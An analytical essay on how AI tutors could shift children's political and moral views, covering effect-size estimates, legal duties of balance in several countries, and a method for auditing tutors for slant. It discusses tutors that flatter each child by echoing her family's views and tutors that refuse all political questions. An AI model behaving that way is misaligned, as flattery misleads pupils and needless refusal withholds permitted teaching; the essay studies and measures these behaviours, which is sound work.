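Nobody appears to have measured how much of this time goes on history, civics or literature. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux, Boeldt and colleagues, 2026) sorted what 3,363 young users of the same monitoring app typed to chatbots. On 62% of the days when a child used a chatbot, the child used it as a tool, for example to solve a problem or answer a question. The other themes included role-play, violence and emotional support, but there was no category for politics or for particular school subjects. In a survey by Preply, a tutoring company, the most common subjects for AI use were English and mathematics, at 42% each, followed by history at 27% (eSchool News, 2025). That survey included recent graduates and asked which subjects people used AI for, not how much time they spent on each.

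The mean of 2.37 minutes a day comes to about 14 hours a year. Suppose the true figure is twice that, because of reading time and other devices. If 62% of that time is practical use, and a quarter of the practical use concerns history, civics or literature, a child with average use spends roughly four and a half hours a year with a chatbot on material that could bear on values. The same steps give about 20 minutes a year for the median user, and about 57 hours for a child who types to chatbots for half an hour a day. The doubling and the quarter are guesses. Use has also grown since early 2025, so the current figures could be several times higher.

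Four and a half hours a year adds up to about 11 hours over two and a half years, more than half as long as the gender lessons in Haryana. But those lessons all concerned one value, while a child's homework might cover topics as different as sonnets and the Roman Republic.

### Why hours alone can't predict the effect

The simplest way to estimate a tutor's influence is to multiply the effect of an hour of teaching by the hours a child spends with the tutor. The table shows this calculation for four of the earlier results. It assumes that China's politics course took about 200 hours over three years, and that the German pupils who left religion class missed all 1,000 hours of it. The German effect is the 0.07 SD effect of the reform divided by the share of pupils who now take ethics (one fifth), which probably overstates the effect of the classes.

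| Source of influence | Effect | Hours | Effect per hour | Implied effect of 4.5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German religion classes | 0.35 SD | 1,000 | 0.00035 SD | 0.002 SD |
| Chinese politics textbooks | 0.1–0.2 SD | 200 | 0.0005–0.001 SD | 0.002–0.005 SD |
| Gender lessons in Haryana | 0.18 SD | 20 | 0.009 SD | 0.04 SD |
| British chatbots, just after the conversation | 0.3–0.4 SD | 0.15 | 2–2.7 SD | 9–12 SD |

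The effect per hour in the last row is more than 5,000 times as large as in the first. Predictions for the same child therefore range from an effect too small for any survey to detect to a shift of 9 SD, which is impossible because it would put her far off the end of any opinion scale.

Some of this variation comes from differences in study design. Chinese students with the old textbooks also took a politics course, so that study measured the effect of changing the textbooks rather than the effect of 200 hours of politics lessons. German pupils who left religion class mostly took ethics instead. The British control group had no persuasive conversation, and minutes after the chatbot finished, the researchers asked participants about the exact issue it had argued.

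The first hour on a subject probably also changes a student's opinion more than the hundredth. A student who has never thought about a housing policy can learn the main arguments for it in nine minutes, and a second hour would mostly repeat them. A longer course covers more subjects, but it may not change any one opinion much more than a short course would.

The schooling results are more useful as totals. A whole course that students had to study and pass exams in usually moved the attitudes it covered by 0.1 or 0.2 SD. Twenty hours on a single value had about the same effect. Homework help with a slight, unintended slant takes less time than the Chinese course and is much less focused than the Haryana lessons, so its effect should be well below 0.1 SD. The table's 0.04 SD is a plausible ceiling for an average user, because a child would reach it only if her homework were as focused as the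 Haryana lessons.

### What happens if the conversation repeats

Experiments with chatbots allow another estimate. If one conversation shifts a child's view by 10 points on a 100-point scale, close to the average shift among British adults, and 40% of that shift lasts a month, 4 points will remain at the end of the month.

Now suppose the child has a conversation like this every month, always on the same issue, and each one adds another 10 points. Just after the second conversation, the shift is 4 + 10 = 14 points. A month later, 40% of that is left, or 5.6 points, and the third conversation brings it to 15.6. The fourth brings it to 16.2. The increases shrink because a larger shift loses more points each month, and the total settles where the monthly loss equals the 10 points gained:

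shift just after each conversation = 10 / (1 − 0.4) = 16.7 points

shift just before the next one = 0.4 × 16.7 = 6.7 points

If the SD of opinions on such a scale is about 27 points, the shift would be 0.62 SD just after the child talks to the tutor and would fall to 0.25 SD between conversations. The lower figure is the better measure of a lasting effect, and it is slightly larger than the effect a rewritten school course usually has.

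These numbers are best read as an upper bound for one conversation a month. The 10 points come from one-sided conversations with chatbots instructed to persuade, and few tutors would return to the same political issue every month. Above all, the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. If the arguments were no longer new and each conversation added only half as much as the one before, the shift would never exceed the 10 points from the first conversation, and it would be under 4 points just after the fourth.

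If conversations were more frequent, the effect of each one would have to diminish at some point. Keeping 40% of a shift over a month is equivalent to keeping about 81% over a week, so if weekly conversations each added 10 points, the total shift would level off at 10 / (1 − 0.81), or more than 50 points. That would take a child who began in the middle of the scale past the end of it.

The true figure could still be above the bound for two reasons. Children may be easier to persuade than adults, as they were in the experiment with the robots. What remains of a shift after the first month may also fade more slowly from then on. If the remaining 4 points were permanent and returns didn't diminish, the total would rise by 4 points with every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for only a month after a single conversation, so their results can't rule this out.

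An experiment with repeated use would settle much of this. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes one in which 600 to 900 adults would either have no designated chatbot, use one freely, or use one instructed to present several perspectives. Researchers would survey them at the start, after three months and after six months. The proposed experiment doesn't include children.

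### Three kinds of tutor

The table gives a range for each of three cases. Each range estimates the lasting shift in the beliefs of a student who actually uses the tutor, on subjects it covers. The ranges are based on judgment about which inputs are plausible, so they are not statistical confidence intervals.

| Tutor | Lasting shift | On a 100-point scale | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
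| Homework tutor with a default slant | 0–0.05 SD | 0–1 point | Small slants on different topics don't add up to a general outlook |
| Compulsory tutor teaching an official line | 0.05–0.2 SD | 1–5 points | Students study its material as they would for an exam |
| Tutor optimized to persuade | 0.05–0.4 SD | 1–11 points | Later conversations work as well as the first |

**A homework tutor with a default slant.** The closest evidence is the strike experiment, in which GPT-4o's default summaries left readers 0.14 SD more liberal than Wikipedia's did. If 40% of that effect lasted a month, the shift would be just under 0.06 SD. It would probably keep fading, because most children study the Seattle strike only once. The default result was also fragile, so zero is a reasonable lower limit.

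The upper limit would be too low if many small slants reinforced each other. A child might read sympathetic accounts of strikers in one lesson, tenants in another and peasants in a third, and come to side with the weaker party in disputes she has never studied. A heavy user's beliefs might then shift by 0.1 SD or more, about as much as a rewritten course would shift them. The curriculum studies suggest this is uncommon, because lessons rarely changed beliefs they did not cover.

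The average effect across a whole school would be smaller still. If 15% of the students with access use the tutor and each moves by 0.05 SD, the average student moves by less than 0.01 SD.

**A compulsory tutor teaching an official line.** The upper end of this range is the effect of China's textbooks. The tutor could have as large an effect if it taught most of a course and students needed its material to pass. It would add much less if students already had a textbook that taught the same line.

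A government can make students open an AI tutor but can't easily make them engage with it. Most students in the Tennessee sessions wrote little to Khanmigo, even though the sessions were compulsory and had a teacher in the room. An exam would give students a reason to read what the tutor wrote even if they disliked it. But the views of China's science students shifted too, so an official tutor might have some effect even on students with little at stake in the exam.

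**A tutor optimized to persuade.** The upper end uses the 15.9 points that Hackenburg and colleagues estimate for their most persuasive combination. With the same monthly pattern as before, the shift just before each new conversation would settle at 0.4 × 15.9 / (1 − 0.4) = 10.6 points, or about 0.4 SD. The lower end is the roughly 1.5 points that would remain a month after the fourth conversation in the example where each conversation adds half as much as the last.

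This range is the widest because it depends on the effect of repeated persuasion by the same chatbot, which no one has measured. The range also applies to only one issue at a time. A tutor would have to hold twenty such conversations a month to have the same effect on each of twenty issues.

The estimates for the first and third cases come from studies of adults. If children were twice as easy to persuade, those ranges would double, and the most persuasive tutor could move a child by 0.8 SD on the issue it targets. The estimate for the second case comes from studies of teenagers, so it would need adjusting only for primary schools.

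In all three cases, the best guess is that the tutor would have an effect near zero on party loyalty. The studies of Taiwan's textbooks and American professors both found effects near zero. A tutor that campaigned openly for a candidate could have a larger effect, but probably not much larger if the candidate were already famous.

### Ten thousand teachers or one tutor

A shift of 0.05 SD matters little to one child, but it could matter more to a country if the same tutor moved every child in the same direction.

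Imagine a school system with 10,000 teachers. Each has a slant, measured by how far it moves their students' attitudes, and these slants have a spread of 0.1 SD around zero. Some teachers move their students left and others move them right. If the slants are independent of each other, they nearly cancel out in the national average, whose spread is the individual spread divided by the square root of the number of teachers:

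0.1 / √10,000 = 0.001 SD

If one AI tutor replaced all the teachers, and its slant came from the same range as theirs, no other slants would offset it. The spread of the national average would then be 0.1 SD, a hundred times larger than with many teachers. The tutor would influence the typical student no more in any one year than a teacher did, but it would push students everywhere in the same direction.

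Independent slants also cancel within a single childhood. If a student has 30 teachers during school, the average of their slants has a spread of 0.1 / √30, or about 0.02 SD. If she had the same tutor throughout, she would get the same slant every year, and it would not average out.

In practice, schools would keep their teachers and add a tutor, so the change would be smaller than in this example. Children also use more than one AI system, but not many more. Maheux and colleagues found that among children who used any AI app, 79% used ChatGPT and 11% used the next most popular app, a study aid called Gauth. Dedicated tutors often run on models from the same few labs, so two competing products can have the same default slant.

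The argument about shared direction applies only to a slant that is the same for every child. Sycophancy pushes different children in different directions, so its effects would largely cancel out in the national average.

The strongest objection to the comparison is that teachers' slants are not independent. Teachers attend similar universities, use the same textbooks and may share a political lean, as professors at American state flagships often do. Suppose a quarter of the variance in teachers' slants comes from a source they all share. The national average would then have a spread of √0.25 × 0.1, or 0.05 SD, however many teachers there were. A common tutor would double that spread, rather than multiply it by a hundred as it would if teachers' slants were independent.

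A slanted tutor would therefore do less harm in a school system whose teachers all lean the same way. If the tutor leaned as they do, it would change little, and a more balanced tutor might even offset their lean. The objection is weaker for schoolteachers than for professors, because what students hear in class seems to follow local opinion. Teachers in a conservative town and a liberal city may lean in opposite directions, but a national tutor would have the same slant in both places.

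The figure of 0.1 SD is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for the effect of teachers' private politics. Baum and colleagues found that professors' politics had almost no effect on their students' party. If the same is true of other attitudes and of schoolteachers, teachers have little influence to cancel out, though a tutor could still have more influence than teachers do.

Even a shared slant would take a long time to affect elections. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, 0.05 SD is 2.5 percentage points. Ten years of school leavers make up about a sixth of the adult population, so if every child used the same tutor and kept the whole shift, national opinion would move by about 0.4 points in ten years. That could decide a very close referendum, but it would probably have less effect on a general election, because party loyalty is harder to change.

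### Rival sources and resistance

Children hear about politics and morality from many people besides a tutor. In the Common Sense Media survey, 26% of teenagers said they usually asked a teacher or parent first when they got stuck on schoolwork, and 10% said they asked an AI app first. Younger children may be more willing to ask a chatbot. *Kids Are Turning to AI Before Adults for Homework Help* (Prothero, 2026) describes another survey by the same organisation, in which nearly a quarter of 9- to 17-year-olds said they would go to a chatbot for help with schoolwork before a trusted adult.

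Children spend far more time on social media than on AI. The children in the first study by Maheux and colleagues spent 1.5 minutes on AI apps for every 100 minutes on social apps. A child would probably see many more posts about politics than replies from an AI tutor.

Competing influences such as parents, friends and the internet are a good reason to discount the estimates from chatbot experiments, but not the estimates from schools. Chinese students were exposed to these influences throughout their three years with the new textbooks, so the shift of 0.1 to 0.2 SD already reflects them. Lowering that figure to account for parents would count their influence twice.

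An official tutor would also have to compete with other AI systems. Among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% said their school had blocked an AI tool, and 59% of those had used a personal device to bypass the block. One instructor in the university trial found that for weekly assignments, students ignored the course's AI and used tools they already had. A government that wanted children to hear only its own account might also need to control the chatbots on their phones.

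Backlash could reduce the effect further or reverse it for some children. The official tutor is the most likely to provoke it, especially if its lessons concern children's own national or ethnic group. A tutor that told children from a minority that their language was backward could well make them more attached to it. A default slant on the causes of a strike is much less likely to provoke backlash, since many children wouldn't notice it.

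Averages can hide backlash. Suppose 90% of students move 0.15 SD towards the official view and the other 10%, all from one minority, move 0.3 SD away from it. The average is still a shift of about 0.1 SD in the intended direction, so a ministry that looked only at the average would think the tutor had worked. The ranges in the table are also averages, so they don't show how a group like this one would respond.

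Students can also resist by not paying attention, which takes much less effort than arguing. In Tennessee, 12.6% of the messages to Khanmigo asked for the answer or were minimal replies such as "idk", and another 9.3% had nothing to do with math. A child who skims the tutor's explanation for a sentence to copy will miss much of its slant, though she may still pick up some from the sentence she copies. In the Common Sense Media survey, a quarter of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork said they sometimes handed in its answers unchanged.

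## Can a rule require balanced teaching from an AI?

A law can require an AI tutor to be balanced, and several countries already require balance from schools. But most of these rules bind teachers, schools or governments, not the company that writes an AI tutor's instructions. The rules also work better for party politics than for moral questions. Most people accept that schools shouldn't tell children which party to support, but they often disagree about whether a moral question is open to dispute.

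### What counts as indoctrination

Rules on balance exist mainly to stop schools from indoctrinating children. Philosophers define indoctrination in several ways, and a slanted AI tutor would meet some definitions but not others.

By one definition, a teacher indoctrinates if she intends pupils to believe something whatever the evidence. A company that set up a tutor to promote a party would then be indoctrinating children, but a tutor with a slant nobody intended would not, however much it changed their beliefs. *When to teach for belief* (Tillson, 2017) points out another problem with judging teaching by its intentions. Two teachers could behave identically and only one would be doing wrong. Tillson would look at what teachers do, including small signals such as nodding at one pupil's opinion and challenging another's. An AI tutor sends similar signals when it praises one child's conclusion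 and asks her classmate for more evidence.

*Indoctrination* (Ranalli, 2022) sorts other definitions by whether they depend on the content, method or outcome of teaching. If teaching an ideology is always indoctrination, ordinary civics lessons are indoctrination too, because democracy is an ideology. Limiting the definition to false ideologies doesn't help much, since people disagree about which ones are false.

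Method-based definitions of indoctrination depend on whether students had a chance to weigh the reasons for a belief. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, the British philosopher of education Michael Hand defines indoctrination as getting people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. Ranalli objects that a school could teach pupils the arguments for God's existence, along with replies to every challenge, and still seem to be indoctrinating them. Persuasive chatbots raise the same difficulty because they give people reasons for only one side, so a method-based definition has to cover what a tutor leaves out.

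The last type of definition depends on outcome, and counts teaching as indoctrination if it leaves students dogmatic, meaning that they dismiss any challenge to their beliefs. This could include a default slant, because the definition doesn't require anyone to have intended the result. But a child who refuses to consider that the Earth is flat is also dogmatic, and her refusal has done her no harm.

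A method-based definition is the most practical basis for a rule about software. An inspector can read a tutor's replies but can't easily find out what its developers intended. The inspector might also have to wait years to see how its students turned out.

The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any neutral definition is possible. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she describes a teacher in Idaho whose school told her to take down a sign that read "Everyone is welcome here" and showed hands of different skin colours. Bare walls also shape children, so they wouldn't be neutral either. Pavel thinks that accusations of indoctrination let people avoid arguing about what schools should teach. That is often true, but a rule can be useful without a neutral definition, because people who disagree about the sign can still agree that a teacher shouldn't tell pupils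 how their parents should vote.

### Which questions are open?

A tutor that has to be balanced on open questions needs a way to recognise them. In 2008, Hand proposed a test he calls the epistemic criterion. Under this test, a teacher should present a question as open only if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. If the evidence settles the question, the teacher should try to persuade pupils of the answer.

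Hand applies the same test to morality. He thinks pupils should come to accept that they ought to keep promises and not cheat, because the reasons for these standards are decisive. He considers the arguments about eating meat inconclusive, so a teacher should explain both sides and let pupils form their own view. He also thinks there are decisive reasons to reject a ban on homosexual acts, and that teachers should help pupils see what is wrong with the arguments for one. He calls it "tantamount to deception" to present settled standards as matters of reasonable disagreement.

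Hand argues that if teachers stay neutral on a proven claim, pupils will learn that evidence doesn't settle anything. Warnick and Smith reply that pupils may simply think the teacher wants them to work out the answer. Their reply matters for tutors like Khanmigo, which withhold answers as a way of teaching. If a child asks whether evolution happened and the tutor asks what evidence would help, the child needn't conclude that scientists are divided. But the tutor must correct her if she reaches the wrong answer.

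Tillson defends a narrower version of the test, limited to claims that would be harmful to get wrong, such as the claim that smoking causes cancer. He also wants teachers to rely on expert consensus, because most teachers know their subjects only through other people's work. The same is true of a language model, which learned from other people's writing. Expert consensus is little help on abortion, though, because people don't agree on who the experts are.

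Hand's test is most open to challenge on moral questions. In *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, he acknowledges that moral education seems to require teaching standards as justified even though reasonable people disagree about morality. He argues that a few basic standards, such as those against killing, stealing and lying, are justified well enough to teach. In *The Poverty of Contractarian Moral Education*, Clayton and Stevens challenge this solution, including the weight he puts on reasonable disagreement.

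Others argue that schools can't be neutral and shouldn't try to be, because a democracy depends on children learning to value it. English schools have a legal duty to promote democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect and tolerance for people of different faiths. A tutor that gave equal time to arguments for and against racial equality would fail in that duty. This is a good objection to a tutor that is neutral about everything, but not to Hand's test, under which teachers should also take sides on some moral questions.

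The difficulty is deciding how far a value like tolerance extends. In *Political impartiality in schools*, last updated in March 2025, England's Department for Education advises teachers to be clear that racism is unacceptable, but to treat withdrawing funding from the police as a partisan proposal. An AI tutor would have to make this kind of distinction many times a day.

### England's duty of balance

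Sections 406 and 407 of the *Education Act 1996* require state schools maintained by local authorities to forbid the promotion of partisan political views in teaching. When political issues come to pupils' attention, these schools must also take reasonably practicable steps to offer "a balanced presentation of opposing views". Similar duties cover academies and private schools. The duties were still in force in January 2026, when a minister restated them in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Schools* (2026).

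The best-known case on these sections concerned Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The government had sent it to every state secondary school, and a father and school governor argued that this was unlawful. According to the New Law Journal's *Education—School—Political Views* (2007), Mr Justice Burton found nine factual errors in the film but let schools show it with a guidance note that put it in context. He ruled that "balanced" means fair and dispassionate, and rejected the father's argument that opposing views must get equal air time. He also ruled that teachers may show partisan material if they set it in context and discuss it properly. By the same reasoning, an AI tutor could write a one-sided speech for a pupil who is preparing for a debate and knows the speech is one-sided.

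The department's advice on outside speakers is probably the closest fit for a tutor. The school remains responsible for what a speaker tells pupils. It should review the material beforehand and keep a teacher in the room, and it may need to hold a follow-up lesson if the talk is one-sided. These precautions work poorly for a tutor that writes each reply on the spot. Thirty pupils may all be having different conversations, and their teacher can't know which pupils need a follow-up lesson.

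The law may not cover homework either. Section 407 applies while pupils are at school or taking part in activities the school provides, so a conversation with a tutor at home could fall outside it, even if the school supplied the tutor. A child's use of their own ChatGPT account almost certainly falls outside it.

### Germany's Beutelsbach Consensus

German teachers follow a professional standard that came out of a meeting in the town of Beutelsbach in 1976, after years of accusations that teachers were manipulating students. *The Beutelsbach Consensus* (Reinhardt, 2016) gives its three principles. Teachers may not "overwhelm" students, which means catching them off guard to give them the desired opinions. They must present whatever is controversial in scholarship and politics as controversial. They should also help students analyse a political situation and their own interests in it, and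 find ways to influence it.

The ban on overwhelming students fits AI tutors well because it covers how a teacher persuades as well as what she teaches. A tutor that presented facts as quickly as some of the British chatbots did might overwhelm a twelve-year-old even if every claim were true.

Reinhardt, who taught civics, explains that a teacher only needs to moderate when students already disagree, but has to introduce other points of view when they all agree. An AI tutor teaches one child at a time, so it would nearly always have to supply the missing side. That would counteract sycophancy, but a tutor that did this mechanically would argue against whatever each child had learned at home. It would do better to explain the opposing view without pressing the child to adopt it.

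Germans disagree about whether the consensus requires neutrality. A Bundestag paper notes that the AfD, a far-right party, regularly cites it to support what the party calls a duty of neutrality. In August 2026, the federal and state agencies for civic education responded with a campaign called "Not neutral". bpb's *50 Jahre Beutelsbacher Konsens* (2026) explains that the agencies must not favour any party, but that the consensus does not require them to be indifferent to attacks on democratic values. In a handout for schools, Politische Bildung Brandenburg acknowledges that the public debate has left some teachers and principals unsure what they may do. A developer writing instructions for an AI tutor in Germany would face the same uncertainty.

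### Europe's human rights court

The European Convention on Human Rights requires states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions when educating children. In *Kjeldsen* (1976), Danish parents objected to compulsory sex education. They lost, but the European Court of Human Rights held that schools must convey information in an "objective, critical and pluralistic manner" and that states may not aim to indoctrinate.

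Norwegian humanist parents won a similar case, *Folgerø*, in 2007, by nine votes to eight. They had objected to a compulsory course on religion and philosophy from which their children could get only a partial exemption. Like Mr Justice Burton, the majority did not treat unequal time as proof of bias, and accepted that Christianity could take up more of the course than other beliefs because of its place in Norway's history. They objected to differences in how the course treated Christianity and other beliefs, and to how hard it was for parents to use the exemption.

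The convention binds states, so parents in Estonia could bring a case against their government, but not against OpenAI, over a tutor in public schools. The remedy would be slow. The *Folgerø* judgment came ten years after the Norwegian course began, and a tutor's model could change many times over such a period.

### American limits on topics and on AI

Several American states restrict how teachers discuss politics, race and sex. Under a 2021 Texas law, nobody may compel a teacher to discuss a currently controversial issue, and a teacher who chooses to discuss one must be objective and free from political bias. Read literally, the rule might not cover an AI tutor, because it applies to "a teacher". Florida's 2022 law also covers curriculum, so it would be easier to apply to an AI tutor that a school had adopted.

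Courts have ruled differently on laws that restrict what teachers can teach. In 2024, a federal judge struck down New Hampshire's law because it was too vague for teachers to know what it banned. In 2025, a federal appeals court let Arkansas enforce a ban on "indoctrination", reasoning that students have no right to make a state teach what it does not want to teach.

An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 is the only rule described here that was written for language models. Under the order, federal agencies should buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 how to apply these principles to their contracts.

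The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't bind a school district that buys its own tutor. It could still affect children if a lab changed its main model to win federal contracts, since tutoring companies rent the same models. But its ban on built-in judgments covers only intentional ones, so it would do little about a slant that developers didn't intend.

### Three questions from a pupil

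The table applies each rule to three questions a pupil might ask a tutor. The table's entries are interpretations, because no court appears to have applied any of these rules to an AI tutor.

| Rule | Did evolution happen? | Is abortion wrong? | Is this party good for the country? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand's test | Yes, and the tutor should try to convince the child | Explain both sides and take neither | Explain both sides and take neither |
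| English law | Teach the science, with no opposing view | Give a balanced account, unless the school teaches a religious doctrine | Explain its policies but never promote it |
| Beutelsbach Consensus | Teach it as settled | Present it as controversial | Present it as controversial, but defend democratic values |
| European Court of Human Rights | Teach the science objectively | Inform the child without indoctrinating her | Inform the child without indoctrinating her |
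| Texas law, if it covers tutors | Teach the science | No duty to discuss it, but no bias if the tutor does | No duty to discuss it, but no bias if the tutor does |
| US order, if it covered the tutor | Answer accurately | No built-in verdict unless the child asks for one or can see it | No built-in verdict unless the child asks for one or can see it |

**Evolution** is the easiest of the three. A tutor should answer yes and explain the evidence. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that states may not require schools to teach creationism whenever they teach evolution. Balance matters more if the child asks whether her pastor is lying. The tutor can explain that many religious people accept evolution and that biology doesn't settle whether God exists. Stronger teaching of evolution didn't reduce Americans' belief in God, so a tutor doesn't have to weaken the science to respect her faith.

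Abortion is harder because the rules require balance but don't specify what a balanced answer contains. A tutor could start with the law where the child lives, then explain the disagreement over the moral status of the fetus and how to weigh it against a woman's right to make decisions about her own body. It would still have to choose between "fetus" and "unborn child" and decide which argument comes last. The child may also be asking because she is pregnant, in which case telling her where to get help matters more than balance.

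The answer could also depend on whether the school is religious. The Department for Education doesn't apply the impartiality duties to views that follow from a religious school's faith. A Catholic school could probably instruct its AI tutor to teach that abortion is wrong, while the same product presented both sides at a non-religious school.

Hand's test would probably require balance on abortion, but only if the arguments are inconclusive. Many people on both sides think their own side's arguments are decisive, and would see a balanced tutor as misleading their children about a serious wrong.

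A named political party is a better subject for a rule because people can more easily agree on the rule's aim. England's Department for Education gives the example of a lesson on party manifestos before an election. Teachers may examine the evidence for each party's claims and correct factual errors, but should not lead pupils to a single conclusion. An AI tutor could follow the same instructions.

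A party that wanted to end free elections would be an exception to balanced teaching, because English schools must promote democracy but may not promote partisan views. An AI tutor could describe the party's proposal accurately, explain that it would end democratic government, and defend democracy, without telling the child whom her family should support.

### False balance and who decides

A badly worded or misunderstood rule can make teaching less accurate. In October 2021, while Texas schools were working out what a new state law required, an administrator in Southlake told teachers that if they had a book about the Holocaust, they should also offer one with an opposing perspective. The district apologised. A teacher can ignore advice like this, but if a developer wrote it into an AI tutor's instructions, the tutor would apply it to every pupil it taught.

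False balance can also mislead people who have seen the correct information. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, people saw how many experts took each side of a question. Those who also read one comment from each side thought the experts were more divided than those who saw only the numbers did. A tutor that gave each side a paragraph might have the same effect, even if it also mentioned that nearly all scientists agree.

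England's Department for Education tries to prevent false balance by separating facts from policies. Schools don't have to present claims that humans aren't changing the climate, but they should give a balanced account of how to respond to climate change. This works less well when a party disputes a factual claim. Most academic economists reject the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, but some politicians campaign on it. A tutor that follows expert consensus should correct a child who repeats the claim, while one that treats a question as open whenever the main parties disagree should present both sides. The department's advice supports both approaches, because it treats issues that divide the main parties as political but also wants teachers to correct factual errors.

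Expert consensus can also lag behind the evidence. As Tillson notes, Darwin may have known that evolution was true while other scientists were still divided. Relying on consensus would have delayed the teaching of evolution, but it would also have kept out many new theories that turned out to be wrong. The delay is a reasonable tradeoff for a tutor that teaches millions of children.

Some liberal philosophers think schools should teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this limit either has absurd consequences or undermines itself. Someone would also have to decide which citizens are reasonable.

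For most AI tutors today, the AI lab and the tutoring company make these decisions. OpenAI's rulebook makes neutrality the default on contested questions, but someone at OpenAI still has to decide which questions are contested.

Governments can make this decision instead, but they have an interest in the answer. Florida's law forbids schools from using lessons to persuade students of views that conflict with the state's list of principles about race and sex, but it doesn't forbid persuading them of the principles themselves. The American order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to keep out of AI, and gives no right-wing example. China goes much further by requiring AI to uphold socialist values.

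The English guidance is more even-handed because its examples of partisan views include both withdrawing funding from the police and privatising public services. But it is only advice on how to apply the law, so a later minister could change the examples without a vote in Parliament. A rule for AI tutors would be harder to misuse if an independent body kept a public list of the questions it treated as settled and explained why.

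### When silence is the safest answer

The easiest way for a company to comply with a rule on balance is to have its tutor refuse political questions. Section 407 requires balance only when political issues come up, and the Texas law says teachers don't have to discuss them. Mary Bousted, then a leader of England's largest teachers' union, warned when the English guidance came out that it could make schools "less likely to engage with" political issues, according to Schools Week. A tutoring company has even more reason to be cautious, because it could lose a contract over a single screenshot of a biased answer, while few parents would notice a refusal.

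A tutor that refuses to answer political questions can still influence what children believe. In a history lesson, it might discuss the benefits of a strike but decline to discuss the harm because the question about harm sounded more political. Even a tutor that refused every political question would leave children to get answers elsewhere, perhaps from a general chatbot at home that no school rule covers.

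Some caution is reasonable with young children. For example, England's Department for Education suggests teaching them general facts about a political figure if they are too young to recognise that other claims are contested. But it also tells schools not to prohibit conversations about age-appropriate political issues. A rule for AI tutors could similarly require them to answer any question within the curriculum at the right level for the child.

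### Does balance make a tutor less persuasive?

No experiment appears to have tested whether children's beliefs change less with a balanced tutor than with a slanted one. In experiments on adults that the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman published in 2007, equally strong opposing arguments largely cancelled each other out, but a strong argument beat a weak one. A tutor could therefore present both sides and still sway a child by making a stronger case for one.

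Mentioning the other side can make a message more persuasive. In 1999, the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe combined the results of many experiments. Messages that raised opposing arguments and refuted them were slightly more persuasive than messages that ignored the other side, while messages that raised them without refuting them were slightly less persuasive. A tutor might tell a child that some people called the Seattle strikers reckless, then explain why those people were wrong. This answer would satisfy a rule that only required both sides to appear, but it could persuade the child more than an openly one-sided answer would.

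An AI that sincerely tries to be neutral may still change opinions, as the neutral assistant did in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues. If people supported the two liberal policies more because they now understood them, and not because the assistant was slanted, a rule that tried to prevent the change would also prevent good teaching.

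## Can audits detect a slanted tutor?

A rule that requires balance is hard to enforce unless someone can measure how balanced a tutor is. An audit of several hundred conversations could detect a moderate slant in what a tutor says. Finding out whether the slant changes children's beliefs would require a study of thousands of students, often tens of thousands. England, the European Union and the United States have all issued rules or standards relevant to AI in schools, but none requires an audit of school tutors for political or moral slant.

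### How an audit would work

Suppose a school system wants to audit an AI tutor that teaches history and civics. The auditors first choose topics from the curriculum. Most should be open to dispute, but a few should have a settled answer, such as whether the Holocaust happened, to catch a tutor that invents a second side. The tutoring company shouldn't see the full list, because it could fix the tutor's answers on those topics without changing the others.

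The auditors then invent pairs of pupils who differ in only one respect. One fourteen-year-old mentions that her mother is a union organiser and asks why the Seattle strikers had no choice. Her counterpart, whose mother owns a shop, asks why the strikers shut down a whole city. Both also submit essays of the same length and quality that reach opposite conclusions.

Each question needs several versions, because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer. *The Ethics Engine* (Van Clief and Kyritsopoulos, 2025) describes software that gives psychological questionnaires to language models. Following a practice from psychology, it asks about the same attitude in many ways, sometimes with the wording reversed, and reports the average and range of the answers. The software also instructs a model to answer as, for example, a progressive activist or a social conservative, and records how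 far its answers move. This is a good way to test how easily someone could make a model partisan, but auditors of a finished tutor should leave its instructions alone and vary the pupil.

Conversations should run for perhaps twenty messages, since a tutor that starts out balanced may drift towards the pupil's view. A second language model can play the pupils, which lets auditors run hundreds of conversations overnight. But a model playing a pupil tends to write full, eager sentences, while many students in the Tennessee trial sent bare answers or "idk". Some scripts should therefore come from real pupils' messages.

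Raters then score the transcripts. For framing, they judge whose side the tutor tells first and in most detail. For omissions, historians who disagree draw up a list of facts that a fair account might include, such as the wartime wage controls and the mayor's fear of revolution. The raters mark which ones appear. For tone, they compare how politely the tutor describes each side and how warmly it praises each essay. Half of the raters lean left and half lean right, and none of them knows which version of the tutor they are reading.

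The auditors keep the scripts and repeat the audit whenever the company changes the model or its instructions. They also add some new scripts each time, in case the company has learned the old ones.

### Fixed slant and flattery

Say the raters combine their judgments into one score per conversation, from −2 (strongly favours the left) to +2 (strongly favours the right). Let L be the average for pupils from left-leaning families and R the average for pupils from right-leaning families. Two different faults then show up separately:

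fixed slant = (L + R) / 2

agreement with the pupil = (R − L) / 2

If L is −0.3 and R is +0.1, the tutor leans left by 0.1 overall and shifts by 0.2 towards whichever child it is talking to. If L is −0.3 and R is +0.3, the fixed slant is zero. An audit that reported only the average would pass this tutor, even though the tutor tells every child what her family already thinks.

The fixed slant also depends on what the raters count as neutral, and people disagree about that. It is more informative when compared with, for example, the slant of the school's textbook or last year's version of the tutor.

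### How many conversations?

Scores vary from one conversation to the next, so a small audit can mistake luck for slant. The standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each of two groups is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s / d)²

Here s is the spread of the scores (their standard deviation) and d is the smallest difference the auditors want to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, so an audit of a tutor with no difference would raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so an audit would detect a real difference of size d four times out of five. With a spread of 0.5 and a difference of 0.1, the result is 2 × 7.84 × 25 = 392 conversations per group, or 784 in all.

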